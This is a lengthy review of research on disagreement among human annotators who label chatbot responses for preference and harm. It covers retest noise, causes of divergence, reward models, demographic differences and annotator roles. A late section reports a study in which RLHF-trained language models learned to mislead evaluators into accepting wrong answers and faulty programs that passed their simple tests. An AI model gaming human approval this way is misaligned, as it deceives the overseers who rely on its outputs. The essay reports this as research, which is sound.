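| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled view |
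|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as a greeting | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Involving values | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A task for the chatbot | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive. They called a score a measurement artifact if it suggested confusion or carelessness. One example was a 47 for a response that only repeated the user's words, which the same annotator had also scored as 1.

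PluriHarms studies the effect of wording with 673 observations from only seven pairs of prompts. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of observations, annotators rated the prompt meant to be less harmful more than 15 points higher. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, but 6 to a more graphic version.

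#### How many of these are real inconsistencies?

Many of the inconsistent pairs in PRISM were not repeated judgments. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. A person who gives different scores to two different responses may like one more than the other.

The paper's figures for PRISM also conflict. In an appendix table that uses the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs are inconsistent, which is 54.9% instead of 19.9%. The median annotator's rate of 56.4% fits the higher figure much better, but that figure may also include many pairs of different responses, so neither percentage is a retest rate.

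The 44 cases can't give us a retest rate either, because the researchers selected them for scores at least 15 points apart. We would also need to know how often people gave similar scores to the same response. Some cases aren't independent, since the three scores for the reply to "Hello" make three inconsistent pairs. The scores also came from conversations, so something said earlier might have made the same reply more or less suitable.

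PluriHarms includes four pairs of similar prompts in which one prompt was supposed to be more harmful. In 106 observations, annotators scored that prompt more than 15 points higher than the other. These ratings were correct by the researchers' own criteria, but they are among the 240 observations behind the 35.7% figure. Leaving them out of the 240 would lower the rate to about 20% (134 of 673).

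Even the pairs labelled equivalent may differ in meaning, because one researcher decided which prompts meant the same thing. One reactor prompt was about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other was about a plan to maximise power output. Annotators rated the first 15 points more harmful on average, so they may have seen a real difference. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app are better evidence of inconsistency. Their average scores differed by only one point, but 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, and the differences went in both directions.

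#### Does the classification identify causes?

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving generic content as non-attitudes, and none of the cases involving values. They take this association as a sign that their categories capture something real. But they chose each case's category partly based on its type of content, including whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so a strong association was likely.

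They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores, and that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Only four of the 44 cases involved values, although the paper is mainly about value judgments. Most of the non-attitudes were about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, where an unreliable score may do little harm.

#### Is it just inattention?

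Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that annotators weren't paying attention. They report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. They also point out that inconsistency varies with content and wording, which they would not expect if people were clicking at random.

This reply makes it unlikely that random clicking explains all the inconsistency, but it doesn't rule out milder inattention. That inattention would also vary with content, since people may skim a greeting because there is little to judge, and then move the slider carelessly. The high scores for responses that only repeated the user's words suggest that some annotators hadn't read them.

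Abercrombie and colleagues' retest gives the reply some support. If a few inattentive people had caused most of the inconsistency, individual retest rates should have varied much more than they did. But ordinary lapses that affect everyone could also produce similar rates across people.

#### Does filtering remove noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. They used this ratio, rather than repeated items, to identify inconsistent annotators, and the resulting filtering reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

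This measure can penalise careful judgment. Suppose that five prompts about weapons range from a question about history to a request for bomb-making instructions. An annotator who scores them 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 has a large variance within the theme, while one who scores all five 90 has none and so looks perfectly consistent. Excluding annotators with high variance may therefore remove some who judge each prompt on its details and keep some who condemn whole topics.

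This could help explain why the supposedly consistent annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. The paper describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The researchers tested the effect on majority labels by repeatedly drawing panels of five annotators and counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The majority label changed for 17 prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts produce the 18.6% figure.

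The result therefore doesn't show that the excluded labels were noise, and Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't yet know whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

### What a proper retest would cost

A planned retest would avoid most of these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, in a different session where possible and otherwise with at least 20 items in between. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label. Repeating 5% adds 500 labels and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

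Five hundred repeats would measure a retest rate of 75% to within about four points. The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person would give a much rougher estimate for each annotator. Someone with a true rate of 75% could easily score 60% or 90% on so few items.

The example would still not separate noise from stable differences between annotators, because only one annotator labels each item. Having a second person label the 500 repeated items would cost another $250 and provide the agreement rate between people used in the formula.

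## How much of the disagreement is lasting difference of taste or value?

Nobody has directly measured how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences of taste or value. Annotators who disagree and each stick to their own answers may differ in taste, moral values, factual beliefs, or how they read a word such as "helpful", and a retest doesn't show which. The evidence suggests that disagreements over preference comparisons are mostly about length, layout and unclear requests, and less often about morality. Demographic groups differ in their harm labels, but any one demographic characteristic explains only a few percent of the variation between annotators.

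### What people disagree about when they compare responses

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed study of why preferences diverge, using the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they treated a difference of one point between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

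A pair counts as diverging if even one of its three to five annotators dissents, so occasional mistakes could produce rates like these. If all annotators had the same preferences but each independently made mistakes on 10% of pairs, three annotators would split on 27% of pairs and four would split on 34%.

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. The table gives the share of diverging pairs in which each cause appeared:

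| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| An error in a response | 14% | 24% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| A refusal because of limited ability | 4% | 4% |
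| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because the disagreement over many pairs had more than one cause. In a typical case, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. In another, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and one response described what such a server does while the other behaved like one. Annotators can disagree about either pair without disagreeing about anything moral.

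Safety matters more in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations. Some of those cases involve values, such as whether a chatbot should list acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. But when both responses refuse, annotators may disagree only about how a refusal should sound.

Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to another 50 pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. The shares in the table are therefore approximate.

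Zhang and colleagues attribute disagreement more to individual preferences than to mistakes because over 75% of the disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. But their categories describe how the two responses differed, which may not be why two people chose differently. They didn't ask the annotators for reasons or repeat any comparisons. Their list has no category for misreading a response or clicking carelessly, so such cases would probably be classified by the most obvious difference between the responses. In the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, noise accounted for about three-quarters of the disagreement on other labelling tasks, so it could account for much of the disagreement here too.

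Even the category for errors includes more than failures to check. One annotator may have overlooked a false statement in a response, or both may have noticed it and cared about it to different degrees.

### What reward models do with divided comparisons

A reward model should give two responses very different scores when nearly everyone prefers the same one, and similar scores when people are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every annotator's choice. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it favoured, on pairs it had not seen in training:

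| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

On MultiPref, the models were as confident about pairs that divided people as about pairs that didn't. On HelpSteer2, they were only slightly less confident about the divided pairs. This is likely when models are trained on majority labels, because a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a four-to-none vote. Training on every label lowered the models' confidence on all kinds of pairs, but did little to distinguish the divided pairs from the rest.

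If developers use such scores for training, the chatbot learns to write for one side of a divided audience. A single score also can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and half dislike.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that predicts an average score and a variance for each response. These give a probability distribution for the difference between two responses' scores. The probability that the difference is within 0.5 of zero is the predicted share of ties, the probability that it is from 0.5 to 1.5 is the share of slight preferences, and the probability that it is larger is the share of significant preferences. Training brings these predicted shares closer to the annotators' labels.

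They then measured how well each model picked out diverging pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models trained on these datasets scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the ordinary ones. Another version, which predicted the full spread of ratings from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

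The text of two responses therefore weakly predicts whether people will disagree about them. This is evidence against disagreements being slips scattered evenly over all pairs. It doesn't establish that the disagreements are lasting, because people also slip more often when two responses are close, and a model may be able to recognise close pairs.

Language models that act as judges also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. One judge named a winner in 74% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 73% of pairs with high agreement. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. Such judges will therefore tend to give lower marks to a chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users would want it to, even though many annotators would support that design decision.

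### Are the dissenting labels mistakes?

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, put much more weight on error. They compared the labels in Anthropic's dataset with the rankings of eight reward models that had scored well on a public benchmark. All eight differed from the crowdworker's choice in 7.1% of comparisons, and five to seven differed from it in another 18.7%. Yeh and colleagues treat these comparisons, about a quarter of the dataset, as a sign of unreliable labels. The share was 39% for comparisons about harm and 21% for helpfulness.

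They then had three annotators relabel 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of agreement with the reward models. The annotators could answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and explained their choices. Yeh and colleagues used these explanations to classify three kinds of problem:

| Source of the problem | All eight models opposed the original label | Both responses were bad | The new annotators disagreed |
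|---|---|---|---|
| The original label was a mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The question was a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People used different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People had different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses were harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses were wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64% applies only to cases within a group that makes up 7.1% of the dataset, so mistakes of this kind account for at most about 4.6% of all the labels. Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the disagreements among the new annotators to mistakes, and 94% to taste, criteria or thresholds. Their findings on disagreement between people are therefore close to those of Zhang and colleagues.

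Some of the original labels are hard to defend by any standard. In one conversation, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The crowdworker preferred a response that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

But eight reward models can't establish that a label is wrong. Reward models can score one response much higher than the other even when people are divided, and models trained on similar data may favor the same kinds of response. Yeh and colleagues accept that the models may not match real human preferences. New annotators also opposed the labels, which is better evidence but still not conclusive. If 30% of people sincerely prefer one response, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer the other 78% of the time.

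Yeh and colleagues also reversed the labels that all eight reward models opposed, removed harm comparisons with low agreement, and trained a chatbot on the revised data. It matched or beat a chatbot trained on the original data in 77 of 100 comparisons. A language model judged those comparisons, so the test shows that the new labels suited another model's preferences. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each version seems to have been tested on labels from its own dataset, and labels edited to match reward models should be easier for a model to predict.

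Two people who agree that both responses are unacceptable could still give opposite labels if they must choose one. The middle column of the table points to this problem, which is neither a mistake nor a lasting difference.

### Do demographic groups see harm differently?

In one conversation in a Google dataset, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 American annotators called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White annotators, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. The researchers suggest that Black annotators were more sensitive to the reference because of the history of racist violence against Black Americans.

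With groups this small, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, and Homan and colleagues picked the conversation as an illustration. Even in this case, race does not explain most of the disagreement. At these rates, two Black annotators would agree on whether the conversation was unsafe about 58% of the time, two White annotators 54% of the time, and a Black and a White annotator 44% of the time.

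A simple rule connects these figures. If two groups call an item unsafe at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

average agreement within the groups − agreement between the groups = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here the right-hand side is 0.34², or about 0.12. A 10-point gap between groups would change agreement by only one point. Agreement rates are therefore a poor way to detect group differences, even when those differences matter to the people in a group.

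Homan and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. Their multilevel model separated the effects of each conversation, each annotator's general tendency to call things unsafe, and the annotator's demographic groups. Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect after the model accounted for other characteristics, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 54% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White annotators of either gender to withhold a "safe" rating. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but its text and one of its captions give opposite directions for that effect.

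The demographic part of the model explained 28 to 30% of the variation in ratings. This part also included the phase of data collection, and the phases differed in their conversations and in where the annotators lived, so the figure can't be the share due to demographics alone. Adding all these variables raised the total variation explained only from 58.8% to 60.4%, because the separate effects for each conversation and annotator had already captured nearly all of the variation these variables explain.

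*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner estimate because it covers only variation between people who labelled the same item. No single characteristic explained more than 1.7% of this variation in DICES, the dataset that Homan and colleagues had analysed. In two datasets about offensive language, the highest figures were 2.6% and 6.2% respectively. Pairs of annotators agreed 63 to 71% of the time, and being in the same demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 points. A 3.1-point change corresponds to a gap of about 18 points between two groups in how often they would call a typical item offensive.

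Wang and colleagues divide each label into the population's typical judgment of the item, a shift associated with the annotator's demographic profile, and a remainder specific to the individual. If the remainder has variance σ² and is independent between people, averaging *n* annotators reduces its variance to σ²/*n* but does not remove the demographic shift. This explains why demographic information was more useful for predicting averages than individual labels. Giving language models an annotator's profile barely improved their predictions of that person's labels (from 58.7% to 58.9% at best, on a measure where guessing scores 50%), but it reduced the average squared error in predicting the whole pool's judgment of an item from 0.19 to 0.13.

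Some of the disagreement that demographics don't explain also comes from lasting differences between individuals. Two people of the same age, race and gender may have firm, opposite views about swearing, and they would still hold those views on a retest. Lasting differences can therefore account for more than the small share of disagreement that demographics explain.

#### Group differences on other tasks

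Effects on other tasks are also mostly modest. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), 630 people rated how harmful they found about 1,000 AI-generated images, from 0 to 4. The probability that a woman's rating was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black annotators compared with White annotators, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest.

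Broad categories can hide more cohesive groups. Rastogi and colleagues calculated the ratio of people's agreement with members of their own group to their agreement with outsiders. It was 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole, but 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found its strongest association between annotators' political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation. The association was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so ideology explained about 7% of the variation in that label. For hate speech it was 0.17, or about 3% of the variation. Yet annotators agreed relatively well about speculation compared with the other labels.

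In other datasets too, low agreement among annotators doesn't show that they disagree along demographic lines. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports higher agreement on politeness (alpha = 0.44) than on chatbot safety (alpha = 0.24), but demographics strongly affected the politeness ratings and only weakly affected the safety ratings.

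Opposite differences between annotators can also cancel out. *Who and What?* (2026) describes earlier research in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Averaging over both kinds of text would hide much of the difference.

There is less evidence on preferences between chatbot responses. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) examined how often people called two models' responses a tie. Among Americans, combinations of age, ethnicity and politics changed this rate by at most 2.0 points beyond what the separate characteristics would predict. This result covers only ties, so these groups could still differ more in which response they prefer.

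### Taste, values, facts and the meaning of words

A gap between groups isn't enough to identify why they disagree. Some annotators may have called the lynching-tree conversation safe because they missed the reference, which is a difference in factual knowledge. Some may have interpreted the question differently and judged the user's words as well as the chatbot's. Others may have understood both the reference and the question but disagreed about how serious the cheerful reply was, which is closer to a difference in values.

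Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate such causes using 350 conversations from DICES. For each annotator, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted when that person would call a conversation unsafe, then compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response. Others objected in two cases that the instructions didn't clearly cover: when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, and when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

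Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern an operational failure and the other two policy ambiguity, and they distinguish both from value pluralism. They warn that ambiguity and pluralism overlap, because clarifying a vague policy often requires a choice between values. The operational failure can also be read differently, because rules fitted to labels can show what an annotator reacted to but not why. An annotator who marks down a pleasant reply to a racist remark may have understood the task and believe that the reply condones racism.

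Annotators' comments show that people can mean very different things by "harmful". Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments on AI-generated images. Annotators sometimes counted distorted faces, poor image quality or a mismatch with the prompt as part of the harm, though standard safety categories leave these out. One image showed a sleeping man with red paint over him. Annotators chose "violent" as a reason 28 times and "not harmful" four times. Several commented on whether viewers would take the paint for blood, which even people with identical attitudes to violence could disagree about.

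Forced choices can also make people look more opposed than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the larger country it formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone who picks 1957 may accept that 1963 is also a reasonable answer.

Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts. Three people saw each prompt with three responses and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the responses were each accepted by at least two people. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same result for about 80% of prompts. So the 79% is no evidence for the researchers' suggestion that acceptance followed shared cultural perspectives. It does show that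 people often find more than one response acceptable when the format lets them say so.

Researchers could separate the four kinds of difference by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible source | What to change or ask | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of a word | Give everyone the same definition, or ask separately about accuracy, clarity and length | Disagreement falls |
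| Factual belief | Give everyone the same relevant facts, such as whether a red stain is paint | Disagreement falls |
| Taste | Ask which response people want for themselves, and whether others may reasonably want the other | People choose differently but accept each other's choices |
| Moral value | Settle the facts and definitions, then ask whether a chatbot should give the response to anyone | People still disagree, and think their answer should apply to everyone |

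Each test would also need repeated items to allow for noise and a follow-up question about whether annotators accept any definition they were given. Changing the item or the instructions is better than relying only on people's explanations, because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, as Oesterling and colleagues point out.

No study here ran the whole set, but Rastogi and colleagues provide a partial test, because they asked annotators both how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful other people would find it. Black annotators gave ratings 0.43 points higher than White annotators did on the first question, but only 0.20 points higher on the second. The gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Both gaps shrank by more than half, so the groups differed less in their beliefs about other people's reactions than in their own reactions. An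 instruction that asks only whether an image is "harmful" leaves annotators to decide which question to answer.

### When is disagreement an error?

Even a lasting difference can count as an error if the annotator's job was to apply someone else's standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators may have when developers train a chatbot on human feedback.

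In the first role, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its developers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. An annotator who disagrees with the designers is by definition mistaken, however sincere or widely shared the opinion. Agreement between annotators is a reasonable check, since they are all trying to reproduce the same judgments.

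Annotators can also serve as evidence. Coyne reads Anthropic's decision to let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves in this way. The meaning of a disagreement then depends on what the labels are evidence of. Two people who disagree about whether a response states a fact correctly can't both be right. But if the labels are meant to show what a community finds offensive, a 70 to 30 split may be accurate, and reporting only the majority's answer would be a mistake.

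In the remaining role, authority, annotators are a representative group with some right to decide how the chatbot should behave, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". Legislators who lose a vote haven't made an error, so Coyne considers agreement measures inappropriate for this role, and for labels meant to record a community's opinions. Choosing annotators because they agree with the designers would defeat the purpose in both cases.

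How a developer should act on the lynching-tree ratings depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. If they were supposed to apply a company policy, the developer can consult the policy and correct whoever misapplied it. If they were supposed to reveal public opinion, the rates of 36% and 70% are the finding. If they had authority to decide, the developer needs a fair voting rule, which includes deciding whether to give extra weight to a group that such a remark is more likely to hurt.

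Coyne argues that most instructions leave the annotator's role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this instruction didn't say whether to use the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why agreement is often low. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning annotators one of three questions about the same responses: which one best fits company policy, which one most people would find offensive, or which one the system should be unable to produce. If agreement rose within each group, some of the apparent conflict over values would be uncertainty about what annotators were supposed to judge.

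Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable role for annotators in each. People with relevant knowledge could judge factual accuracy, and a representative panel could judge contested questions about harm. Developers could often let each user choose length and layout, which come up in many of the pairs that annotators disagreed on in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

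## Does low agreement show that a judgment is hard to check?

Low agreement does not by itself show that a judgment is hard to check. People who can each check a response quickly and correctly will still disagree if they apply different standards. If they share a standard, frequent disagreement means that individuals are often wrong, but their combined judgment may still be reliable. High agreement doesn't show that checking is easy either, because people often make the same mistake.

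### Different standards

Beren Millidge claimed that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Millidge wrote that very few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, or good for bad. In response, a commenter called eggsyntax on the internet forum LessWrong thought this was false because people differ wildly about what is good, for example about whether Biden, or Trump, was a great president. Another commenter defended Millidge, replying that the claim concerned people who misjudge something by their own values, not by someone else's.

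If the reply is right, people may still find outcomes easy to check, but only against their own values. An admirer of Trump and an admirer of Biden may both be judging correctly by their own values. They may also share values and disagree about what each president's policies achieved, in which case at least one of them is wrong. If error means departing from your own values, other people's labels are poor evidence of it, because annotators could agree on only 63% of comparisons even if they all judged correctly every time.

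The reply doesn't settle whose standard to use in training the model. Even if everyone checks perfectly, they may split 60 to 40, and a chatbot trained to give the more popular response will then disappoint the other 40%.

Certificates, the quickly checkable evidence that defines problems in NP, illustrate the same point more exactly. Suppose two people each want a delivery route through the same 20 towns. One needs a route shorter than 500 kilometres, and the other needs a route that avoids motorways. Finding a suitable route may take either of them a long time, but checking a proposed one is fast and accurate. The first person adds up the distances, and the second looks at the type of each road. They will still disagree about every short route that uses a motorway and every long route that avoids them. They disagree because they are checking different requirements, so their disagreement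 is not evidence of how hard either requirement is to check.

Annotators rarely have such explicit standards. Another LessWrong commenter gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves your own long-term values. If you could write a rule that scored refrigerators by those values, you could buy the one with the highest score, but nobody can write that rule. Disagreement about chatbot responses may likewise mean that people have different standards, or that they have no settled standard to check against, and only the second makes the judgment hard for each person.

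Two groups can also apply consistent standards that have almost nothing in common. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. Both groups had the same instructions and rated coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were responding to something in common. But their average correlated with the experts' average at between 0.01 and 0.07.

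Agreement would have been a bad guide to which group to trust. The experts' alpha was 0.41 in their first round, compared with 0.49 for the crowdworkers. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round, when they could see one another's scores. Sixteen systems had written the summaries, and which system wrote a summary explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' labels were therefore useless for comparing the systems, even though the crowdworkers agreed with one another more than the experts did in their first round. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and the data don't show why the groups differed.

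### Shared mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts for the experiments on AI advice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Each question had two possible answers, one correct. On the hardest question, about a canoe, only 19% of students chose the correct answer. Two students picked at random would agree 69% of the time (0.19² + 0.81²), about as often as annotators agree on preferences. If we assumed that the students did better than guessing, we would infer from this agreement that 81% of them were right.

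Training can make shared mistakes more common by rewarding whatever people tend to accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They had people evaluate small language models before and after such training. In one task, evaluators read a model's answer to a question about a long passage and its argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

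The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often evaluators accepted wrong ones:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

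Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more often. Measuring agreement would not have exposed this problem. If evaluators were equally likely to accept every wrong answer, a rise in acceptance from 46.7% to 70.2% would raise their agreement on those answers from 50% to 58%, because more evaluators would make the same mistake.

The programming results contain more direct evidence of shared error. Evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If correctness were the only link between two evaluators' verdicts, they would correlate at about 0.49², or 0.24. Much of their agreement must therefore have come from something else, probably their similar methods. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of an evaluator's tests. Lack of effort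 doesn't explain the mistakes, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward to imitate these testing habits, so the experiment doesn't show how often current chatbots mislead people. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

A confident tone can have a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment that varied how assertive responses were. Assertiveness distorted annotators' judgments of which errors a response contained, and annotators preferred more assertive responses.

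In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the measured feature most closely associated with how factual people found a response. The association was weak (0.16), and longer responses may actually contain more facts.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied length to test its effect. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write versions of 30 pieces of legal work, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. When 51 lawyers compared the versions, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but it was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons.

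The researchers therefore took 300 comparisons between an excellent version and a weaker one, and replaced the weaker version with a new one that was longer than the excellent version. The same lawyers preferred the excellent version in 43.7% of the new pairs, down from 70.3%. Some of this drop may have been reasonable, because the longer replacements may have included useful analysis. If reversing which version was longer changed nothing else, and length helped either version equally, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent version about 57% of the time when both were the same length.

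In the original comparisons, each lawyer matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. That rate doesn't show that their preference depended so much on length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a similar problem with responses to clinical cases. The preferred responses were longer, and preference was negatively associated with ratings on safety criteria.

People can also overlook small errors in text that is mostly right. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summary sentences that people had labelled faithful to their source. Five AI judges unanimously found an unsupported claim in 13.9% of these sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in another. A manual review of ten flagged sentences from each dataset confirmed four errors in the first and five in the second, which suggests that about 5% of the approved sentences contained a real error. With only 20 reviews, this estimate is rough.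 Some annotators may also have applied a looser standard, noticing the error but still considering the sentence faithful overall.

### Independent mistakes and majority votes

If annotators' mistakes are independent, low agreement between individuals can hide a reliable group. Under the simple model that links agreement to accuracy, judges who agree 63% of the time are each right with probability *p* = 0.755. A majority of five is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

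10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 0.90.

A majority vote among three annotators would be right 85% of the time, and among nine, 95% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The 63% agreement at Anthropic, one of the lowest published rates for preference comparisons, is therefore compatible with a judgment that five people could usually get right by majority vote.

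Pooling people's choices can help a lot. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers' individual choices matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, but rankings based on all the choices for each task had an average correlation of 0.908 with it. However, pooling also strengthens any bias that people share. After the lengths were reversed, the lawyers preferred the excellent version 43.7% of the time on average. If five lawyers each had that chance of preferring it and chose independently, a majority would prefer it only 38% of the time.

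#### When some items mislead everyone

Suppose that annotators are each right 75.5% of the time on ordinary items but only 24.5% of the time on misleading ones, such as well-written responses that contain a hidden error. They agree 63% of the time on both kinds of item, so the agreement rate gives no clue to how many items are misleading:

| Share of misleading items | Agreement | Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of five | Accuracy of a very large majority |
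|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 76% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 63% | 65% | 74% | 80% |
| 40% | 63% | 55% | 58% | 60% |

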